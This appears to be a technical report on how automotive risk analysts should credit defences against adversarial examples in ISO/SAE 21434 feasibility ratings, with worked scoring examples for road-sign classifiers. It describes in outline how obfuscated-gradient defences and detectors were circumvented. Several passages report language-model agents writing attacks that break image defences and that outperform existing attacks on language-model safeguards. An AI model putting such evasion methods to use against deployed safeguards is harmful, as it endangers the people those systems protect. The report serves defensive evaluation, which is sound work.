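All four leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), a step that developers add after training to suppress small variations in the model's internal signals. In the method's own tests on a smaller CIFAR-10 model, the step raised robust accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6% or 55.3%, depending on the setting, under the strongest of the attacks tried, some of which were designed to get around it. Because the gain was only 2 to 4 points, most of the leaders' robustness probably comes from their adversarial training.

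Attacks at 8/255 make the leading CIFAR-10 model misclassify about 20% of the images it would otherwise get right. The figure for the leading ImageNet model is about 21%. Ordinary classifiers fail on nearly all images at such budgets, so adversarial training greatly reduces attack success within the tested set of changes.

Some of the remaining failures may not matter to a risk analyst. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images on which AutoAttack defeated its best model and showed them to people and to the language model GPT-4. It classed 727 of them as invalid because the attack had, in effect, changed what was in the picture. The paper's scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, close to the human figure of 90.46%, so a target of 100% would make little sense on this benchmark.

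A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images causes errors even without an attacker, so the safety analysis should include them. On ImageNet, an average defended model loses 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and classifies 46.7% of attacked images correctly. If an undefended model gets every attacked image wrong and all errors are equally serious, the defence reduces total errors only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. A manufacturer may still want the defence when attacks are rarer, because an attacker can aim for the most dangerous errors.

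### Changes that the training left out

Resistance to one kind of change often doesn't extend to others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) covers 32 attacks of five types against models that were each trained against one type. Training against elastic deformations, which bend the image, gave little protection against other types and sometimes made the model more vulnerable to them.

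*MultiRobustBench* (2023) found a similar result in a broader comparison, which tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including spatial distortions and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack in the set. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across several norms for ten RobustBench models.

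Developers can train against several kinds of change at once. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) compares training on whichever change raises the loss most with training on all of them together. Both methods gave higher accuracy against the combined attacks than training on a single kind. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), the best models trained on several norms also withstood a set of unfamiliar attacks almost twice as often as the best of the other models.

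Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes to architecture and training improved robustness to the kind of perturbation used in training, and improved it even more for other kinds. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that adversarial training gives no benefit against perturbations not used in training, but should credit that benefit only if a test has shown it. For a sticker on a road sign, that means a test with stickers. The *RobustBench* (2020) paper warns that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use, because the benchmark's threat models may not represent all realistic ones.

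### How analysts turn a defence into a lower rating

Some analysts credit a defence by putting a lower success rate into a formula, as in Yamaguchi and Aoki's attack tree. They need success rates from before and after the defence was added, measured on the same inputs, using the attack path's perturbation and an attacker who knows about the defence. The tester also has to repeat the other attacks. In Yamaguchi and Aoki's tree, adversarial training stopped several attacks but raised the total attack probability, because one query-based method became more successful.

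Other evaluators add points for expertise or time, on the grounds that a robust model must be harder to attack. These points need to be supported by a record of the days, queries and tools that people of a stated skill level needed to reach the same success rate with and without the defence. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, similarly says that an evaluation must include the budget an attacker needs to break a known defence.

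Such records are scarce. Schröder and Breier measured effort directly, but only on an undefended network, and they lacked the data to compare it with defended ones.

The analyst can also list the defence as a treatment and leave the rating unchanged, as Pavlitska and colleagues did when they recommended adversarial training against a sticker. This needs the least evidence, since the analyst only has to argue that the defence is relevant to the attack path. But the risk value also stays the same, and if the manufacturer later wants to report a lower one, it will need the evidence it skipped earlier.

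### Less success without more effort

A robustness test usually measures how much a defence lowers an attack's success rate at a fixed level of effort. A feasibility rating instead depends on how much more effort the attack takes to reach the same success rate as against the undefended model.

The tests by Park and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show how different these can be. After 1,000 queries, their attack succeeded on 82.0% of images for an ordinary classifier and on 22.5% for an adversarially trained one, a drop of nearly 60 points. The effort depends on what the attacker needs:

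| Required success rate | Ordinary classifier | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Within 100 queries | Within 1,000 queries |
| 50% | Within 1,000 queries | Not reached within 1,000 |

For an attacker content with 20%, the defence adds at most about 900 queries. At one query a second, these take about 15 minutes and add no points for elapsed time. At 100 queries a day, the search takes up to ten days instead of one, which adds 4 points. An expert's attack with no other obstacle then goes from 6 points to 10, and its feasibility is still high.

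The test gives no effort figure for an attacker who needs 50%. The attack might reach 50% after 2,000 queries, or never. If no amount of work would be enough, the analyst should look for another method instead of inventing points for this one.

More running time won't necessarily help the attacker, either. *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining* (Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth, 2024) found no general relation between how long an attack ran and how well it worked. The allowed size of the change and the step size mattered more. The tests used support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, on artificial data, so the result may not hold for large image models. Retraining on attacked samples also quickly came to need a lot of computation, but the defender has to supply that, so it doesn't affect the rating.

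A lower success rate means more work mainly when the attacker makes repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, a fall in the success rate from 80% to 20% per attempt raises the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success from 2 to 14. At one attempt a day, the elapsed time score rises from 1 point to 4.

### Breier and Hou's rules for hardware

Chip security has a similar problem. A data sheet lists a countermeasure, and the analyst is tempted to score it as resistance. Breier and Hou propose four rules for rating a hardware step in an attack path:

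- Rate a follower who repeats a known attack, unless evidence shows that each unit requires the preparatory work again. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives followers plenty of time to get hold of the method.
- Set the window of opportunity by the attacker with the widest access among those who could cause the damage. If a secret is the same in all units, that is someone with a spare unit in a laboratory and no time limit.
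- Give no credit for the implementation's resistance until the required evidence exists. Until then, use reference values from attacks on unprotected hardware.
- Once the evidence exists, set each factor to the level it supports and refer to the evidence in the rating.

They accept two classes of evidence. Documented evidence is a summary of an evaluation, from the supplier or a third party, that covers the specific function in the configuration used. Demonstrated evidence is test results on production-representative hardware and software that the assessment team can review for itself. A description of the design counts as neither, because it shows that a protection exists but not how strong it is. In one of their examples, a cipher used a parity bit to detect faults, but this was ineffective against a laser, which typically flips several neighbouring bits at once.

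The required class of evidence depends on the impact and on how far the attack reaches. If the impact is major or severe, and the attack either works across many units or defeats a mechanism that other protections rely on, only demonstrated evidence is enough. If the damage stays with one unit, documented evidence is enough, unless someone has already published an attack on the same family of components.

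The evidence for a defence can change the rating greatly. In the worked example, an attacker measures power consumption to extract a vehicle's own communication keys from a security module. With the supplier's evaluation summary, the attack path scores 27 points, so feasibility is very low and the risk value is 2. With only a statement that the module has countermeasures, the path scores 8 points, so feasibility is high and the risk value is 5.

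### Extending the rules to learned models

Breier and Hou wrote these rules for attacks on chips and say that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility. They neither propose nor test extending the rules to adversarial examples.

The rule that a design description earns no credit also works well for adversarial training. "We trained the model adversarially at 8/255" is such a description, and it establishes little, given that the fast method collapsed in half its runs. A leaderboard result for the same architecture isn't much better, because it applies to someone else's parameters. Documented evidence would be a test summary for the supplier's own model that states the attacks, the budget, the number of attempts and the model version. Demonstrated evidence would be reviewable results for the parameters that ship, tested with the camera and image processing that ship with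 them. A sign reader would usually need demonstrated evidence, because a misread sign can cause a severe accident and one pattern may work on every car with the same model.

The follower rule also applies here. Once someone publishes a working pattern, the next attacker only has to print it. If the pattern must suit the individual sign and its surroundings, attackers repeat some of the work for each sign, and the analyst can count that work.

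Window of opportunity is harder to transfer. An attacker can develop a pattern on a spare camera unit without a time limit but still has to put it on a sign in front of someone else's car. The unlimited window therefore applies only to development, and the analyst should base the window rating for the whole attack path on access to the sign.

The rule against credit also needs a reference value. For hardware, Breier and Hou derive theirs from published attacks, but no agreed values seem to exist for classifiers. The nearest substitute is a test of the same model without the defence. A rating based on that test would keep the points for difficulties unrelated to the defence, such as making a printed pattern work at an angle, provided there is evidence for them. If it dropped those points, the rule would rate every digital attack as if it were easy to carry out physically.

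The analogy with chip testing fails most clearly in what the tests measure. Chip tests often yield the number of measurements or the time an attack needs, which an analyst can score directly. A robustness test can report only that 25% of images failed, even when it uses exactly the right model and meets every condition for demonstrated evidence. That figure may show whether the attack reaches the required success rate, but an analyst can't use it to rate the expertise or time the attack needs.

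A classifier's resistance also varies between inputs. In the chip example, the attacker either extracts the key or doesn't, whereas a classifier may resist attacks on one sign and fail on another, and an attacker who can choose will pick the weak one. Test evidence also goes out of date faster than it does for the chip. A new training run produces a different model, so each update that changes the parameters requires repeating at least the decisive tests.

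### Targeted attack feasibility

Targeted attack feasibility, from ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is the feasibility level an attack path should have once controls are in place. For example, a carmaker might require that an attack on the sign reader have "low" feasibility or lower. This target is a requirement for the supplier and shouldn't appear as the current rating until evidence shows that the product meets it.

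Suppose a proficient attacker needs a week to fool the undefended sign reader, with zero points for knowledge, window and equipment. The attack scores 1 point for elapsed time and 3 for expertise, so the total is 4 and feasibility is high. Low feasibility starts at 20 points. Raising the required expertise isn't enough to reach it, since even needing a team of experts scores only 8, for a total of 9. If the defence makes the proficient attacker work for more than a month, elapsed time scores 17 points and the total rises to 20, so feasibility is low.

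The carmaker could turn this into a test requirement. The defence would pass only if a proficient tester, given the model, the code and a description of the defence, failed to reach an agreed success rate on speed-limit signs after a month's work. One tester's failure is modest evidence, because the next may have a better idea. But it is much closer to the target than a robust accuracy of 75%, which can't be compared directly with 20 points.

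Under the follower rule, a path can also miss its target even though the product hasn't changed. If somebody publishes a finished attack after two months of work, a follower may again need only days. If the carmaker sets the target for the whole threat scenario, it applies to every path, including taping a printed sign over the real one, which adversarial training does nothing to stop.

### Detectors, purification, query limits and a second sensor

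Other defences can affect different factors, and each needs its own evidence before it earns any points.

| Defence | Factor it could affect | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Input detector | Window of opportunity, if an alarm ends the attack | Detection and false alarm rates against attacks that try to fool the detector too; the product's response to an alarm |
| Input purification | Expertise or elapsed time, if attacks take more work | Effort of an attack computed with the purification step included |
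| Query limit | Elapsed time | The actual limit on the deployed interface, and proof that attackers can't avoid it |
| Second sensor | Expertise, equipment or elapsed time | Attacks on both sensors together; the rule for resolving disagreements |

An input detector, which flags suspicious images, can earn credit only if the product responds usefully to the alarm, for example by ignoring the sign and keeping a safe speed. False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. If a car reads 200 signs a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises two false alarms a day. A manufacturer that makes the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms has to use the resulting lower detection rate in its evidence.

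Purification alters the image before classification, for example by smoothing it, to try to remove the attacker's pattern. An attacker who has the purification program may be able to compute a pattern that still works after purification. If this takes only an extra afternoon, the attack feasibility rating may stay the same even if older attacks succeed much less often.

A query limit is the easiest of the four defences to convert into points, because the evidence for it is already expressed in queries per day, but it should get no points if the attacker can bypass the interface.

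A second sensor can be a strong defence if the attacker has to fool it in a different way. A laser scanner may still detect a pedestrian whom the camera misses, but it can't normally read a printed speed limit. A second camera with the same classifier can read the limit, but the same sticker may fool both. Suppose an attack fools one sensor 20% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail 2% of the time. If one pattern works on both, the joint failure rate can be as high as 10%, so the second sensor only halves the attack's success rate. An analyst can't multiply the two rates unless a joint test shows that the failures are independent.

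### Counting the same defence twice

Breier and Hou's review criteria require each consideration to enter the rating only once. This rule is easy to break with defences for learned models, because a robustness result can look like evidence of both a lower chance of success and a harder job for the attacker.

Suppose a scheme multiplies success rate by ease of use, and a defence cuts the success rate from 80% to 20%. If the analyst also lowers ease of use from 0.9 to 0.3 because "the model is now hard to attack", the product falls from 0.72 to 0.06, a factor of 12. The test supports only a factor of 4. The other factor of 3 comes from counting the same result again as a judgement about ease of use.

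In the attack-potential table, the mistake can combine one attacker's time with another's expertise. Suppose a layman has a ready-made pattern that works on half of all attempts and can try it once a day. Reaching a 95% chance of success takes 5 days, so the path scores 1 point. If a defence reduces the chance per attempt to 5%, the layman needs 59 days and the score rises to 17, which is medium feasibility. The analyst then adds 3 points for a proficient attacker, reasoning that the defended model needs a better attack. This brings the total to 20 and lowers feasibility to low.

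But the low rating combines the proficient attacker's skill with the layman's success rate. The proficient attacker wouldn't need 59 days if the better attack works. Suppose it restores the 50% success rate and takes a day to adapt. The attack then takes 6 days and scores 1 + 3 = 4 points. The layman's path has medium feasibility and the proficient attacker's has high feasibility, so the threat scenario is rated high under the standard's example rule.

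A defence can raise both the expertise and time ratings if the same attacker faces both obstacles, for example if only an expert can adapt the attack and even the expert's version needs 59 tries. The analyst can check this by listing everything a single attacker does, from obtaining the model to the last attempt, and scoring that sequence once. The defence is then not scored separately, because the days, skills and tools on the list already include its effect.

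## Adaptive evaluation and the withdrawal of credit

An attacker who knows that a product has a defence can design an attack to get around it. A static evaluation doesn't test for this, because it uses existing attacks not designed for that defence. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies the finished defence and builds an attack against it. Researchers have repeatedly used adaptive attacks to break defences that had done well in static evaluations. An analyst who granted credit for the static results then has to withdraw it.

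Developers still publish static evaluations. *AD²* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that disturb a self-driving car's vision with injected signals, and its tests assume attackers who don't know about the detector. The paper argues that an adaptive attacker would need very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise makes hard to produce. That may be true, but it wasn't tested, so an analyst who requires evidence before giving credit would assign no points for this difficulty.

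### How a weak defence can look strong

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, so they fail if the gradient is useless, even when many adversarial examples exist. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of ten levels before classification. A tiny change usually rounds to the same level, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. An attack such as PGD then has no direction to move in. The test report shows high robust accuracy, although a change that pushes enough values over a rounding threshold might still fool the classifier.

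*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three ways in which defences obscure the gradients that attacks use. Operations such as rounding make the gradient zero or wrong, random choices during classification make it different each time, and very long computations make it vanishingly small or unusably large.

They also found ways around all three. If a rounding or cleaning step g barely changes the image, the attacker runs the complete defence but ignores g when computing the gradient of the classifier f:

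gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at g(x)

The approximation is rough, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example. Against a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over k random versions of the computation:

gradient ≈ (∇f₁(x) + ∇f₂(x) + … + ∇fₖ(x)) ÷ k

Ten versions were enough against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. For long computations, the attacker can use the same approximation or rewrite the search to avoid the long loop.

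A test can also stop too early. The designers of the defence that switches off parts of the network had tested it only with a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps, as needed, and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

Other attacks pursue the wrong objective. If a product has a detector, an attack that only tries to fool the classifier does nothing to avoid the alarm. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, solved this by treating "adversarial" as an additional label. If Zᵢ(x) is the classifier's score for label i, and the detector's output D(x) is positive when it raises an alarm, then

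score of the additional label = (D(x) + 1) × highest Zᵢ(x)

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 10. If D is 0.2, the additional label scores 12 and the enlarged classifier chooses it, but if D is −0.2, it scores 8 and the classifier chooses an ordinary label. An ordinary targeted attack on the enlarged classifier therefore finds images that fool the original classifier without triggering the detector.

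The formula doesn't work for every detector. One detector runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off (dropout) and raises an alarm if the answers vary. It caught 60% of the images from this attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the objective, whose values varied too much in size for the search to work. They replaced it with an average over several fixed versions of the network, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first objective, they would have reported that the detector resisted an adaptive attack.

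### Faulty attack code

Even a suitable attack gives misleading results if its code is poor. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe AttackBench, a benchmark that compares attacks instead of defences. They ran 102 attacks against nine networks, giving each attack the same limit on computation. For every network, they combined the best results of all the attacks into one curve and scored each attack by how close it came to that curve.

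One strong attack, APGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues say such differences often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of error measure. They also found code that crashed or mixed up label numbers. AttackBench keeps the best adversarial example found during a run, whereas many libraries return the one from the last step, which may be worse.

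These scores measure closeness to the best known results, so an analyst can't use them to correct a success rate. They do show why a weak result from one library earns the defence no points. An attacker who downloads a different free library may do much better with little extra effort.

### Warning signs in a test report

An analyst can find some of these problems without running an attack. The first five signs in the table come from Athalye and colleagues, and the last two from Carlini and Wagner.

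| Result in the report | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack | The longer attack should do at least as well, so it is probably stuck |
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attacks | The white-box attacker has more information, so the gradients are probably useless |
| Success stays below 100% with no limit on the change | The attacker could replace the whole image, so the attack is working badly |
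| Random changes succeed where gradient attacks fail | The gradient attacks are missing examples that trial and error can find |
| A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | The larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows |
| A detector has only an overall accuracy figure | The figure can hide a high rate of false alarms |
| All tests use small pictures of handwritten digits | Some defences work only on such pictures |

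The results in the paper that introduced thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, included a warning sign. The model kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples computed on another model.

Tests on images of digits can also mislead because the images have black borders. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that seemed to have found a statistical difference between normal and adversarial images, but the difference came from faint values the attacks had put in the borders. It disappeared on colour pictures.

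Measured accuracy also depends on how testers combine the results of several attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 50 of 100 images, but on different ones. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, yet an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the most successful attack separately for each image.

A report without warning signs can still be wrong, because the list may not cover every case of misleading gradients. Before paying for an adaptive evaluation, an analyst can ask the supplier for cheaper checks, such as repeating the test with a very large budget and with about 100,000 random changes per image.

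### The record of broken defences

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. A stronger attack that didn't try to avoid the detector made six of the ten much less effective than their designers had believed. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five gave no additional robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the ten detectors was a second network. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of the attacks that did not account for it. An attack designed to fool both networks succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

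In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that the designers had set for attackers. The table shows several of their results. The budgets and datasets differ between rows.

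| Defence | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

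The paper that introduced random resizing dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient over random versions of the image was enough to carry it out.

By 2020, more designers were trying to attack their own defences, but the results were still unreliable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

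In the same year, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks that RobustBench uses. It needs no tuning, and one of its attacks works without gradients, which helps when a defence hides them. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

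AutoAttack is a strong evaluation, but it is static and does not adapt to the particular defence. A good AutoAttack score is a reasonable minimum, but the analyst still needs an adaptive test. *Auto-ART* reports that a later attack by Guo and colleagues did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

Defences have continued to fail. According to *Auto-ART*, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that diffusion purification, which cleans images with an image generator, loses its apparent robustness once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples the randomness properly. The defence still failed when it took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. In October 2025, researchers bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, most of which had originally reported almost no successful attacks.

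### How adversarial training held up

The two defences from ICLR 2018 that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove their claims. The standard version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Cascade adversarial training, a faster variant, kept 15%, against a claimed 16%, at about half that budget. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) likewise calls adversarial training one of the few defences to keep any advantage under adaptive evaluation.

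At 8/255, the average CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench does about six points better than the standard version did in 2018.

Adding another defence can make a model less robust. A model that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept only 30% accuracy under attack, 17 points less than adversarial training alone, because its designers had trained it against a weak attack. An analyst therefore shouldn't carry over credit for adversarial training to a product that combines it with another defence.

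*Auto-ART* reports that Li and colleagues found misleading gradients in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, at certain values of training settings such as batch size and learning rate. Adversarial training's good record makes it a promising candidate for credit, but the shipped model still needs its own test.

### Automated attackers

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one needs careful adjustment to the defence. If so, breaking a new defence would still require an expert. Language-model agents have since weakened this argument.

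*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025, preprint) collects 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a training course. An agent has to write an attack on each defence, and the attack succeeds if it reduces the defended model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on ordinary images.

The agent works through four stages: running the defence, obtaining a usable gradient, making a one-step attack, and extending it to many steps. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 research implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. It often got stuck on the same obstacles as earlier human testers, such as operations without a useful gradient.

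The published version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), includes a newer model, Claude Opus 4, which broke 30% of the research implementations. A combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. There appears to be no 2026 update for image defences, and current models are much more capable, so 37% is probably too low for today's agents. For language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

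Attacks by agents can also be cheap. In the preprint, model usage cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. The agent needed 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics card, though it isn't clear whether this covers one defence or all 75. Either way, the running time scores at most 1 point in ISO/SAE 21434's example table. If a proficient attacker can operate the agent and doesn't have to build it first, the attack scores at most 4 points before adding any for access to the target or knowledge of it.

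An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust. None of the language models broke any of the 16 defences written with an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. An agent's successes also need checking, because the benchmark may contain simplified or badly tuned versions of some defences. An analyst should have the agent attack the actual product, and should put a date on any points that assume only a human expert could do the work.

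### What a successful break supports

A successful adaptive attack shows that an attacker can carry out that step of the attack path. If the testers kept a log, the analyst can also score the days, skills and equipment the attack required. Research papers on broken defences are much less useful for this scoring because they focus on accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues write that researchers typically don't regard breaking a single defence as worth publishing, and that they consider it much easier than breaking a conventional security system. This suggests that a specialist often needs only modest effort to break a defence, but it is indirect evidence rather than a measurement.

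An attack also takes less effort when the testers release their work. Suppose an expert breaks the defence of a face-recognition lock in three weeks, using model parameters that the manufacturer keeps confidential. The analyst rates access to the door as moderate.

| Factor | Expert who develops the attack | Attacker with the released code | Attacker with a finished pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | three weeks: 4 | three days: 1 | a few hours: 0 |
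| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 | layman: 0 |
| Knowledge | confidential: 7 | confidential: 7 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Sum and feasibility | 21: low | 15: medium | 4: high |

Releasing the code lowers the score by 6 points but doesn't help the attacker get the parameters. Releasing a pattern that works on every lock also removes the need for the parameters. The split between identification and exploitation therefore depends on both whether the testers succeed and what they publish.

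The 7 points for confidential parameters also need evidence. Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who knew how a detector worked but had neither its parameters nor its training data. Images computed on a substitute model fooled the original 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than for an undefended model.

Secrecy might help other defences more, so *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests whether nine defences still work against adaptive attackers who can't see inside the model. If a white-box attack breaks a defence, the analyst must withdraw credit on white-box paths, but credit on a black-box path depends on a test with an adaptive black-box attacker.

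### What a failed attempt supports

A single successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, but a failed attempt shows only that the people who tried didn't succeed with the time and methods they used. A report of an adaptive evaluation that found no successful attack therefore has to describe the effort in detail.

| The report should state | Use in the rating |
|---|---|
| Working hours for each person, and the calendar time | Elapsed time |
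| The testers' skills, their experience with adaptive attacks, and any role in designing the defence | Expertise, and how much weight the failure deserves |
| Access to parameters, source code, training data and random values | Knowledge of the item |
| Hardware and computing hours | Equipment and elapsed time |
| Every attack tried, with its objective, number of steps and best success rate | Whether the testers missed an obvious approach |

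The last row matters because testers may call an attack a failure even though it would be good enough for some attackers. Athalye and colleagues achieved a 45% success rate against Defense-GAN, a defence that rebuilds images of digits with a generative model, and counted this as only a partial break. That rate is enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once in three attempts.

If an expert with full access fails after ten days, the analyst knows that this expert would need longer. In ISO/SAE 21434's example table, this supports 4 points for elapsed time and 6 for expertise, so the feasibility rating is still high.

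A larger team makes little difference. If several experts fail after four weeks, the result supports 8 points for expertise and 4 for time, a total of 12. Under these example values, a failed attempt of up to a month can't move the rating out of "high" on time and expertise alone. If a single expert fails after more than a month, the score for elapsed time rises by 13 points, which lowers the rating to "low".

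Extending a test from four weeks to five could lower the rating by two levels, although the extra week adds little evidence. The analyst should be cautious about that drop, especially if the testers ran out of ideas in the second week and spent the rest of the time on longer computations.

Longer computation should have little effect on the feasibility rating. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, and that it isn't meaningful to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps. A run that stops after 100 steps because the test budget ran out is therefore incomplete.

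How much a failed attack shows also depends on who attempted it. The designers of the thirteen defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study had tried adaptive attacks but missed the weaknesses that outsiders later found, perhaps because they lacked experience with such attacks or had little incentive to keep looking. Failure by an independent team is better evidence, and failure by two teams with different approaches is better still. The analyst can also ask the team to attack a version of the defence with a known weakness. If the team doesn't find it, their failure against the real defence shows very little.

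### Withdrawing credit

Suppose a manufacturer argues from static results that breaking its detector would take several experts up to six months. That attack scores 25 points (8 for expertise and 17 for time), so its feasibility is very low. An outside expert then breaks the detector in three weeks. This attack scores 10 points (6 for expertise and 4 for time), so feasibility rises to high. If the impact is severe, the risk value in the standard's example matrix rises from 2 to 5, even though the product has not changed.

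The analyst can still count some effects of a broken defence. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten that they hadn't completely broken, because an attack on colour pictures needed changes about five times as large. The changes were still too small for people to notice, so the increase would add no points on a path that relies on human inspection. On a path where any increase makes the attack harder, the analyst could keep part of the credit.

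The decision is harder when an attack breaks a defence similar to the supplier's. If both defences use the same cleaning step and the supplier's credit rests on static tests, the analyst should suspend the credit until someone has tried the new attack on the product. If the supplier's adaptive evaluation already covered that attack, the credit can stay. Analysts can decide this more easily if each rating lists the attacks used in the tests that support its credit.

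### Whether untested defences should start without credit

The re-tests support giving an untested defence no points. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. A wrongly credited defence can also expose, at once, every product that uses the same model.

Researchers didn't choose the defences they attacked at random. They may look for easy targets, and a failed attack is harder to publish than a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences to illustrate a range of strategies, so their success in breaking all thirteen isn't an estimate of how often defences fail. Carlini and colleagues found 1,652 papers that might propose defences, and most of those defences have probably never faced an independent attack. Their benchmark also includes only a few variants of adversarial training, the approach with the best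 record.

This objection applies less to the two earlier studies. Carlini and Wagner examined the first seven papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues examined every defence at one conference that met their criteria, so neither group could simply pick the weakest. Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine at least partly. If those nine were a random sample of similar defences, the true share of breakable ones would lie between about 40% and 97%. The designers of one of the seven said they hadn't intended it as a defence, and leaving it out gives six of eight.

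Even 40% would be too high to grant points based on a description or a static test. The record thus justifies starting without credit, but it doesn't show that most defences in products are worthless. Products may use defences that no researcher has studied, and some may be better than the published ones. The manufacturer can earn the credit with an adaptive evaluation, and there are good reasons to expect some of the robustness from adversarial training to survive one.

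Certified defences need separate treatment. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with proofs, so the seven breaks say nothing about them.

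## A worked conversion for a road-sign classifier

Suppose a carmaker's driver-assistance system reads stop signs with a camera and a learned classifier. In the threat scenario, the car fails to register a stop sign and drives into crossing traffic, and the impact is severe. In the attack path, a third party with no access to the car puts an adversarial sticker on the sign.

The attacker wants one particular car to miss the sign the next time it passes, so the analyst sets the required success rate at 50% per drive-by before looking at any results. Testers compute a sticker with public attack code and drive past the sign 50 times. The car misses the sign on 40 runs, or 80%. The supplier then retrains the classifier with adversarial training, and the testers repeat the test with the same code. The car now misses the sign on 5 runs, or 10%.

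The testers count drive-bys because a success rate per video frame could be very misleading. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that commercial systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work at every moment when the system could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has an independent 80% chance of working at each, it hides the sign on only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of drive-bys.

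### From 5 points to 24 and back

The table scores the path at each stage with the example values of ISO/SAE 21434.

| Stage | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum and feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, public code | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5: high |
| Adversarial training, cautious analyst | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11: high |
| Adversarial training, optimistic analyst | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24: low |
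| After an adaptive evaluation | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11: high |
| After release of the new attack code | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5: high |

An attacker targeting the undefended classifier buys a spare camera unit, adapts the public code, prints a few stickers and tests them at home. This takes three or four days, and attaching the sticker takes a few minutes. The Common Criteria's general evaluation method, from which the automotive table derives, counts all this work as elapsed time, so the attack path scores 1 point for time. Running and adjusting somebody else's code takes a proficient person, which adds 3 points. Knowledge scores zero because the code is public and anyone can buy the unit. Equipment also scores zero because a computer, a printer and adhesive film are standard.

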